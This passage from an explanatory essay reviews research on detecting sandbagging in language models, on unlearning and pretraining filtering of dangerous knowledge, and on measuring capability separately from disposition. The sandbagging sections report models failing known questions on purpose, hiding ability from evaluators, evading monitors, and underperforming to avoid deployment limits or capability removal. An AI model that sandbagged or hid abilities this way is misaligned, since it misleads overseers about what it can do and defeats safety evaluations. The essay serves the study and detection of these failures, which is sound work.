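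Another defendant correctly answered 6 out of 20 questions about a killing. A person with genuine amnesia would have to guess, and would score 6 or lower 5.8% of the time. The chance that a low scorer has amnesia also depends on how common feigning is, so Zago and colleagues are wrong to conclude that there was a less than 6% chance that his amnesia was genuine. If half of all feigners score this low and 50 out of 100 defendants are feigning, about 3 of the 28 low scorers will have genuine amnesia. If only 10 are feigning, about half of the low scorers will. An evaluator who screens many AI models for sandbagging needs a much stricter threshold than 6%, or most of the alarms may be false.

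Many feigners also escape the test. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that checking for below-chance scores catches 40–60% of them in laboratory studies. About 40% choose wrong answers on purpose, but 45–50% mix right and wrong answers so that their score looks like guesswork. This mixing may still be detectable, because people trying to imitate a random sequence of two options switch between them about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% in a truly random sequence.

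### Imitating a weaker student

A model can underperform on purpose without scoring near chance. Suppose a model can answer 90 of 100 questions correctly but is told to score 50. It would have to miss 40 of those 90 questions, or about 44%. If each question comes in a separate conversation, the model can't keep count, but if it answered each of the 90 wrongly with 44% probability, its score would still usually land within about five points of 50. Since 50 is twice the chance score on a four-option test, an evaluator looking for scores below chance would find nothing wrong.

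Van der Weij and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of sandbagging by language models in 2024. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one of their experiments, in which the system prompt instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers on dangerous subjects to questions it answered correctly under other instructions, while its general performance held up.

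The researchers also told models to hit a target score, and found that whoever controls a model can shape its test results this way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar, later experiment by developers at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The developers measured each model's normal score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, then asked it to reach a particular lower score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also more prone to underperform on request. If this pattern holds, hiding an ability this way should become easier as models improve.

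One possible check is to compare a model's accuracy on easy and hard questions. A weaker student mostly misses the hard ones, while a model that deliberately misses a random 44% of the questions it can answer will also miss many easy ones. Van der Weij and colleagues proposed using such profiles to detect sandbagging. A model that can judge difficulty could still pass this check by missing only the harder questions.

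### Failing without using the answer

Experiments on small models show that an instruction to fail can lower a score without producing deliberate avoidance of the right answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, gave three models 2,000 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so a guesser would get 10% right. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning in writing first. Their psychology scores show how much the wording of the instruction mattered:

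| Instruction | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 63.2% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| Deliberately underperform | 61.6% | 41.8% | 60.4% |
| Answer as a struggling student | 65.3% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| Pick the least likely answer | 5.4% | 34.3% | 3.0% |

No model scored below chance in any of the four subjects when told to underperform. The instruction had little effect on Qwen and Phi. Llama's scores fell, but mainly because it chose option E or F 58% of the time. In physics, it did 33 percentage points better than usual on questions whose right answer was E.

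This could have been a quirk of the order of the test's options, so in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) rotated them. Llama still chose E about half the time. It got 72% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it answered normally. But the letter didn't determine every answer, because Llama chose the same letter before and after the rotation on only 37% of questions. Cacioli had decided in advance that 50% would show it was following position.

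A model could score about 10% by choosing E every time, without reading the questions, so most of Llama's drop required no knowledge of the right answers. Evaluators can also check for a skew in answer positions, which the total score doesn't reveal. But a model that picks its wrong answers by their content would not produce this skew.

Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when the instruction was specific enough. When asked for the least likely answer, both scored between 2% and 6% in every subject except law, where they stayed close to chance. An evaluator who had only told them to underperform would have wrongly concluded that they couldn't fail on purpose.

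The results also suggest that choosing a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one. Qwen normally got 34% of the physics questions right, which is what it would score if it knew 26% of the answers and guessed the rest. When asked for the least likely answer, it got 3% right. It would have got about 7% right if it had avoided only the answers it knew and guessed on the rest, so it could probably rule out some options even when it didn't know the right one. The comparison is rough because only about 170 physics questions came with that instruction.

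Llama had the opposite problem. It followed the instruction to underperform, but when asked for the least likely answer to psychology questions, it still picked the right one 34% of the time, more than three times the chance rate. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) told this model and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, to work out the right answer and then avoid it. The models chose the letter I for 99.9% and 87.4% of questions respectively, and scored close to chance. Both also chose I every time when asked for a letter without being given a question.

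These two models knew many right answers, but Cacioli's prompts couldn't get them to use that knowledge to choose wrong ones. At least for small models and prompts of this kind, this counts against the second strength of the symmetry claim, that someone can bring both behaviours out of a system. A short program could easily produce wrong answers from Llama's knowledge by replacing each of its normal answers with the next letter. The program would be wrong on every question Llama gets right, and would score about 5% in psychology if Llama's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options.

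Larger models may manage without such help. The models Cacioli tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and they couldn't write down the right answer before choosing a different one. In the last of these studies, the two Llama models' scores fell to 14.2% and 18.5% when they were told to imitate a much weaker model. Both scores are above chance, so a test that flags only below-chance scores could have missed even these small models. However, they concentrated their answers on one letter, which an evaluator could have noticed.

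### Failing without being asked

A model that fails when told to has shown that it can fail on purpose, but evaluators also want to know whether it would do so without an instruction. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment that falls between these two cases. The prompt gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research, and added that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it did without this warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. It had worked out without being told that failing would serve the goal. But the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat, so the result doesn't establish how the model would behave on a test without them.

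In *Propensities Please* (October 2026), Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues presented a harmless test as a dangerous one. They gave the model Kimi K2.6 ordinary data-analysis questions, and added a note to some of them saying that the question belonged to a "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery". The note said that the model had already answered ten questions correctly, and that any model that got more than ten right would have its capability for sabotage removed. The invented organisation behind the test relied on a version of the symmetry claim, that a model able to get an analysis exactly right could also deliberately get one wrong without anyone noticing.

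Haroen and colleagues counted an answer as sandbagging only if it was wrong, the model had answered the same question correctly without the note, and a second model found signs of deliberate failure in the full record, including the reasoning. They then fine-tuned Kimi on about 220,000 tokens of invented documents that described the battery as real and repeated the test.

| Version of the model | Questions without the note | Questions with the note |
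|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0% sandbagged | 43% sandbagged |
| After fine-tuning | 0% sandbagged | 96% sandbagged |

The fine-tuning seems to have worked mainly by changing what Kimi believed about the test. Before fine-tuning, Kimi doubted the note in about half of its attempts, and in those it nearly always answered honestly. When it accepted the note, it already sandbagged about 95% of the time. Fine-tuning also raised the overall sandbagging rate on six other versions of the prompt, from 47% to 86%.

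This is good evidence that a capable model can selectively fail questions it knows how to answer. It is weak evidence that Kimi would do so unasked, because the system prompt gave it the sole goal of helping as many users as possible and told it to stay below the level that would get it judged dangerous and to keep this secret. The experiment still suggests that ordinary questions can be a poor test of a model's disposition to sandbag, since a model that never sandbags on them might do so on almost every question it believes to be a dangerous-capability test.

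Before writing such prompts, Haroen and colleagues looked for models that would, without being told to, hide a tendency to misbehave. They tested 13 open-weight models in scenarios where misbehaving would avert a threat, such as being shut down. None of the models showed signs of behaving well just because someone was watching. In most cases they either refused to misbehave, citing honesty, or misbehaved even though they recognised the test. This is mildly reassuring, but the tests didn't measure deliberate underperformance, and they left out closed models such as GPT and Claude.

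The evidence that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can underperform on purpose is much stronger than the evidence that it tends to. OpenAI's system card reports that when the company pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without detection. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Transformer quotes the card as saying that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. Williams is well placed to notice such behaviour, but he was expressing a concern rather than reporting a measurement. A lack of confirmed cases would not be very reassuring either, since OpenAI expects that it would miss them.

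Evaluators could test whether a model is disposed to underperform without being asked. They would give it the same questions with and without a note like the one Haroen and colleagues used, leaving out any instruction to underperform. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the model gets 25 right only without the note and 5 right only with it. If the note made no difference, each of these 30 questions would be equally likely to fall in either group, and 25 or more would fall in the first group about once in 6,200 tests. The model might score 80 without the note and 60 with it, so this comparison can expose a model that imitates a weaker student even when both scores are far above chance.

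The evaluators would still have to rule out refusals and confusion caused by the note. The method also needs questions that look harmless without the note. A question about making a virus more transmissible looks dangerous either way, so a model disposed to sandbag might fail both versions, and the evaluators would see no difference.

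## Removing the harmful ability and keeping the harmless one

A model cannot withhold an ability it lacks. If a developer could make a model good at a safe task but unable to do the matching unsafe one, the symmetry claim would be false for that pair, and the developer could use the inability argument again. Developers can attempt this through unlearning, which tries to remove an ability the model already has, or through data filtering, which removes the relevant text before pretraining so that the model never acquires the ability.

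### Unlearning and relearning

Most unlearning methods use two sets of text: a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. One simple method trains the model to minimise

loss = −(prediction error on the forget set) + α × (prediction error on the retain set),

where α sets how strongly training protects the other abilities. Without the second term, the model can lose its command of language, as GPT-2 did when researchers trained it to predict toxic comments badly. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when it reads forget-set text and keeps them close to the originals when it reads anything else.

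A low score after unlearning could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer uses it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger designed a test to distinguish the two. They used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. After applying unlearning to all the facts, they retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. The retraining couldn't teach the model those 157 facts, so if it could now recall them, unlearning must have left them in its weights.

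For every method tested, the retrained model recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived, though the figure somewhat overstates how much because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be about 53%, or roughly four-fifths of the original lead over guessing.

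Also in 2024, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* reported that retraining a model on related text could be enough to restore a name it had unlearned. Researchers took a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books and retrained it on passages about characters close to Hermione that did not mention her. The model then produced her name again.

Most later methods have the same weakness. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining on 10% or 30% of the forgotten material restored much of the rest. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on even separate, harmless data can bring forgotten content back. Ideally, this would not happen in a model retrained without that content. *BLADE* (August 2026) reports that its new method is also vulnerable to retraining.

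Some evidence does suggest that harmful knowledge can be removed. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most unlearning methods cut accuracy to below 40% (guessing would give 35%), but it rose to about 50% after five rounds of retraining on similar material. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 40%, but five rounds may not be enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

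Most unlearned models are therefore poor counterexamples to the symmetry claim, because retraining can recover most of the removed ability with little effort, even when prompting alone does not reveal it.

### Copying the treated model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can behave almost exactly as if it had never learned something and still retain the ability. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean, the model that had originally learned Korean picked it up much faster than the English-only model.

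A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, a method known as distillation. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so distillation had passed on the behaviour without the hidden ability.

This suggests applying ordinary unlearning and then distilling the treated model into a fresh one. Lee and colleagues tried this on a model that could do arithmetic, aiming to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division. The best unlearning method left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The distilled model relearned the removed operations much more slowly than the model that had only undergone unlearning.

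Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the treated model and repairing it:

new weight = (1 − α) × treated weight + α × β × random noise.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.212. The damaged model then learns to copy the treated one. More damage makes the forgotten ability harder to restore but takes more computing power to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted retraining as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computing power.

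The results were weaker on a more realistic test, which used a 2-billion-parameter Google model and questions about biology and cybersecurity. The method slowed relearning but also lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

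### Leaving the text out of pretraining

In the most detailed filtering experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They tried to keep the models from learning biology that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological attacks. They listed key terms from 24,453 relevant documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strict filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those for a final training stage. A looser version used a trained classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

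A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test for this knowledge just by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model judges each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss in common sense, reading comprehension or subjects outside biology.

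O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers for 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard, which trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activations.

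Supplying the missing information in the prompt was much more effective. The filtered models did well when each question came with the summary of a paper containing the answer, because they could still read and apply facts they lacked. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the answer. O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is not enough to make a model safe when its weights are public. However, the paper points out that a model that needs the facts in its prompt may add little to what a person with a search engine could do.

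Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to lose, and the researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost accuracy.

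A finer filter can separate closely related subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data, because a document on another subject may contain a few sentences of medicine. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they discarded whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams. The finer filter slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

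### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Filtering makes knowledge harder to restore than unlearning does, but restoring it can still cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. The data may cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training data.

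Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model.

A model can gain an ability from a little retraining even if it didn't have that ability before. Deeb and Roger recovered facts that their retraining data didn't contain, so the model must already have had them. Maiwald and colleagues retrained their models on the kind of data that the filter had removed, which probably taught them much of what they were missing. In the terms used earlier for fine-tuning, a little training can reveal an ability that remains after unlearning, whereas after filtering, training has to teach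 what is missing. The difference may not matter to an attacker, but it matters for the symmetry claim because only the filtered model really has one ability without the other.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made that gap harder to fill. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then interrupted pretraining at regular intervals to train the model to predict some of those documents badly. For models with about 1 billion parameters, they measured how much medical text each one needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model:

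| Treatment | Medical text needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering whole documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did.

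The 0.10 million tokens for ordinary filtering can't be compared directly with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, without learning the facts needed to answer questions. The models also differed in size and in the subject removed.

### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

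Filtering gives every user the same model, including a vaccine researcher who needs the missing knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative called GRAM, developed with the company AE Studio. The model has a separate module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, for example, it uses its general knowledge to predict the text, but training adjusts only the virology module. The developer can later delete that module or leave it in place for trusted users. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

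In models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and the missing knowledge was about as hard to restore. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which may be a poor measure of what they could do with the knowledge. The accompanying paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), also reports that letting sensitive text change the general part of the model, as well as the module, makes the model better at the sensitive subject but leaves more of that knowledge behind when the module is deleted.

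*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used a related method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and the method removed less of the model's other knowledge than filtering did. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead leaves the model's knowledge and capability intact but changes its disposition. It trains the model to refuse hazardous questions unless the operator's software adds a special marker to the start of the reply.

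### Toxic text that made models less toxic

If filtering worked for every kind of harm, removing toxic text from pretraining should make a model easier to keep polite. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found the opposite. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then steered each model away from toxicity and scored its output from 0 to 100:

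| Pretraining text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% toxic | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model before steering, but much less toxic after it. Strong steering damaged its general ability to predict text more than it damaged the clean model's. Weak steering did little damage to either model, and it still left the model trained on toxic text less toxic than the clean model was after strong steering.

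The benefit shrank when toxic posts made up more than 10% of the text, and it depended on the method of detoxification. With 10% toxic text, training on another AI model's preferences between answers lowered the score to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. Fine-tuning on good examples lowered it only to 37.6, compared with 39.3 for the clean model. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the model trained on some toxic text, a difference that could be due to chance.

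The likely explanation is that avoiding something can depend on representing it. A person who has never heard a particular insult, for example, may use it by accident. If a model has seen little toxic text, the direction that steering subtracts may overlap with the directions for unrelated ideas, so steering removes too much of those ideas and too little of the toxicity. In support of this, Li and colleagues found that simple classifiers using the models' internal representations identified toxic text slightly more accurately in models trained on more of it.

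This doesn't seem to apply to every subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model that had never seen medical words learned to do so better than the unfiltered one. They suggest it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is different because most of the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones, so the model has to recognise how they are used. The way a developer filters also matters, since the model trained without whole medical documents did worse and refused many ordinary questions.

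O'Brien and colleagues propose a related distinction between scientific knowledge and tendencies. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove it. A tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many sources.

### Which pairs come apart

Harmful and harmless abilities look separable when the harmful one needs specific facts that the harmless one doesn't. Much of biology is useful without the facts that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out, and their models lost little performance on other tasks. Even then, the separation holds only while nobody gives the model those facts. Among the language models of published size in these filtering experiments, the largest has 6.9 billion parameters, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from general science.

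Repairing and attacking software are harder to separate because both depend on understanding how programs work and fail. Anthropic has tried to limit the ability to attack. ITPro quotes the company as saying that while training Claude Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber abilities. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes the model as similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity but better overall. The effort may therefore have had some effect, but to show this, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a model trained the same way except for that effort.

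Anthropic deliberately did not train Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cyber tasks. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of cases in one test, close to the 80% for the restricted model Mythos 5. But it turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. This is good evidence that a model can be much better at finding flaws, which defenders also need to do, than at exploiting them, which only attackers need to do.

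Neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 had training aimed at cyber tasks, but Opus 5 was much better at attacks. The blogger onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*, quotes Anthropic's results on a test of writing exploits for a web browser. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cyber skill to its general improvement. By September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. Leaving out training on attacks can hold a model back for a while, but developers who keep improving the model's general programming ability should expect its attacks to improve too.

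Harmful persuasion looks even harder to separate from harmless persuasion. A developer could filter conspiracy theories out of the training data, but the model would then be worse at debunking them, and a user could still describe a theory in the prompt. The model would also keep the ability to choose evidence and fit an argument to a particular listener, which is necessary for arguing either side.

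## How an evaluation can score both directions

A developer who can't remove a harmful ability without losing the matching harmless one needs to know how strong each ability is and how readily the model uses it. Many evaluations report only how often a model does something harmful. A low rate may mean that the model can't do it, that it can but tends not to, or that it avoided the harmful behaviour only because it detected the test.

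These explanations are hard to tell apart even in a carefully built test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of very difficult hacking tasks in which the company planted a second copy of the answer on a neighbouring system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did. It was probably able to, because breaking into the neighbouring system takes about as much skill as some of the easier tasks in the set. But Astra speculated a good deal about the test in its written reasoning, mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, so the result can't fully establish whether it was respecting the limit or suspected a trick.

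### Four measurements instead of one

An evaluator learns more by measuring both capability ("can") and disposition ("does") for each behaviour. In the table, Model A is the invented model used earlier to explain capability, and Model B is a new invented one.

| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Can repair: success rate with the best elicitation | 75% | 74% |
| Does repair: share of ordinary requests it attempts | 100% | 100% |
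| Can attack: success rate with the best elicitation | 70% | 4% |
| Does attack: share of ordinary requests it attempts | 2% | 2% |

Model A is safe only while its safeguards hold, whereas Model B's developer could make an inability argument if 4% is low enough. An evaluator who counted only refusals would miss this difference, because both models refuse 98% of requests for attacks.

The repair figures also matter, because Model B's poor attack results alone could just mean that it is a weak model. Since it repairs software as well as Model A does but can hardly attack it, Model B is close to a counterexample to the symmetry claim.

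A simple rate works for requests that a model should always accept or always refuse. Many dispositions are harder to score because a model can have too much of a tendency or too little.

### Too little and too much

In most ability tests, success rises steadily with ability. Item response theory usually expresses this as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability near that difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and more ability never lowers the chance of success.

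Too much caution can lead to a worse choice, as can too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the example of choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. An overcautious chooser takes the certain $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. On a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk and negative numbers mean seeking it, the paper places the dispositions that lead to the right choice between −3 and 1.

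Their formula multiplies two curves:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)),

where θ is now the model's disposition, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band. The first curve brings success down when the model has too little of the disposition, and the second does so when it has too much.

Without the corrections A and a′, the formula would predict too low a success rate for narrow bands. With a slope of 1, it would give a model exactly in the middle of a band four levels wide a 78% chance of success, but only 39% if the band were one level wide. Suppose a model must choose the pot with more money, and a red pot holds $100. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice if the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong preference does if it holds $200. The $101 question has a much narrower band, but a model with no preference should get both right every time.

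The researchers therefore adjust the slope and the height of the curve. With r as half the width of the band,

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1,

A = 1 / σ(a′r)².

The adjusted slope a′ is steeper for narrow bands and close to the original for wide ones. The factor A raises the peak to exactly 1.

For the gamble, the band runs from −3 to 1, so r is 2. With a slope of 1, a′ is about 1.65 and A is about 1.075. A model at 1, the upper limit, succeeds with probability 1.075 × 0.999 × 0.5, or about 0.54. Other dispositions give:

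| Disposition θ | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.04 |
| −3 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.04 |

The chance of success at either limit of the band is close to even, so the limits play the same role as difficulty in an ability test. With a slope of 1, that chance stays between 0.50 and 0.57 however wide the band is. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve and A both become 1, a′ becomes a, and the formula reduces to the one for ability. In this model, an ability is therefore a tendency for which having more never lowers the chance of success.

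The band needs two numbers because its midpoint doesn't show its width. A question that a system with any disposition can answer and one that only a perfectly neutral system can answer would both have a midpoint of zero.

To measure a model, an evaluator asks it many questions with known bands and finds the value of θ that makes the model's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. Both poles of a trait then lie on one scale, so the evaluator can compare how far a model moves in each direction.

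### Pushing models towards each pole

The researchers used about 350 multiple-choice questions for each of four traits: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being sociable, and giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. The questions were easy so that wrong answers would reflect disposition rather than inability. GPT-4.1 assigned a band to each question, following written guidelines. Twelve models then answered the questions under seven system prompts, ranging from −3 to +3. For risk, the prompts ran from an "absolute and unconditional preference for maximum possible upside" to an equally absolute preference for certainty.

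The correlation between the trait level specified in the prompt and the measured level was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and trait. In most cases, then, changing the instructions reliably moved the disposition in either direction. Sociability was the exception, with only four of the twelve models reaching 0.9.

A model can have a high correlation without reaching both poles. Llama 3.2, a small model, had a correlation of 0.95 for giving uninformed opinions, but its measured level rose only from −1.64 to −0.18, so it remained slightly on the cautious side even under the most extreme instruction to speak out. It is unclear whether the model resisted the instruction or lacked the ability to follow it.

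A low correlation also doesn't prove that a model resists instructions. The researchers describe GPT-4o as resisting instructions about sociability because its correlation was 0.60, but the correlation is 0.99 if one setting is left out. In that setting, the prompt told GPT-4o to be as unsociable as possible, and the estimate was 1.44 with a standard error of 1.96, so its true position could have been almost anywhere on the scale.

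Given the same instruction, a model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored 2.74, which would mean it had become extremely sociable. It may have done the opposite of what it was told. But success is low both above and below a band, so if a model fails nearly every question, its failures are consistent with either extreme. Checking which wrong answers it chose could settle this.

The researchers also tested whether dispositions help to predict which questions a model will get right. They trained a classifier on how much each question demands of 18 abilities, then added the model's bands for three dispositions. The questions came from six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, none of which was designed to measure dispositions. On benchmarks the classifier had not seen, adding the bands helped it rank a question the model got right above one it got wrong about two more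 times in every hundred (a gain of 0.019). On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could be due to chance. Dispositions probably matter little in written exams, and the researchers expect them to matter more for agents and in social situations.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, published in October 2026, extends the method to 28 dispositions, including altruism, need for power and Machiavellianism. For each one, half of the questions test for too much of it and half for too little, so a model can't do well by always leaning the same way. One example in the guidelines of too little cooperativeness is an agent that loses its own power grid because it won't connect to a neighbour's. An agent that takes on most of a partner's files and risks a crash has too much.

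The battery measures cooperativeness and competitiveness as separate dispositions because an agent can be high in both, as players in team games often are. An evaluator who assumed they were opposites might measure one and wrongly infer the other.

GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 questions, each with an intended band. GPT-5.1 then judged the bands without seeing the intended ones. It matched them exactly in 30.5% of cases and came within one level at both ends in 83.2%. This suggests the questions are fairly consistent, but both models worked from the same guidelines and could share the same mistakes. The researchers have not yet used the battery to measure any AI system, so nobody knows how well it predicts behaviour.

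### Results before and after safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call for developers to publish two sets of results on dangerous requests, one from a version of the model that refuses nothing and one from the version the public uses. These correspond to the two attack rows in the table of invented models.

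Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the public versions almost never refused. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send, and kept the 39 requests that an automatic filter classified as unsafe.

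A shorter version, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), sets arbitrary limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance:

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Conclusion under these limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | May be safe behind a controlled service, if its weights stay secret |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | May be safe even with wider access |
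| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | May be safe even with wider access |

GPT-4o and o1 look the same on accuracy, and o1 and Gemini look the same on compliance, so both figures are needed to tell the three models apart. Both also remain useful if the limits change. If 80% accuracy were acceptable, none of the models would be too dangerous to release, but GPT-4o's high compliance would still be a reason to fix its safeguards before a more capable successor arrived.

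The figures are weak evidence about these models, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a weapon, and 39 requests are too few for a precise rate. If a model complied with 5 of them, its true rate for requests of this kind could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%, a range that includes the 20% limit. The comparison also omits harmless chemistry, so it can't show whether Gemini's lower score comes from a specific gap or from weaker knowledge of chemistry in general.

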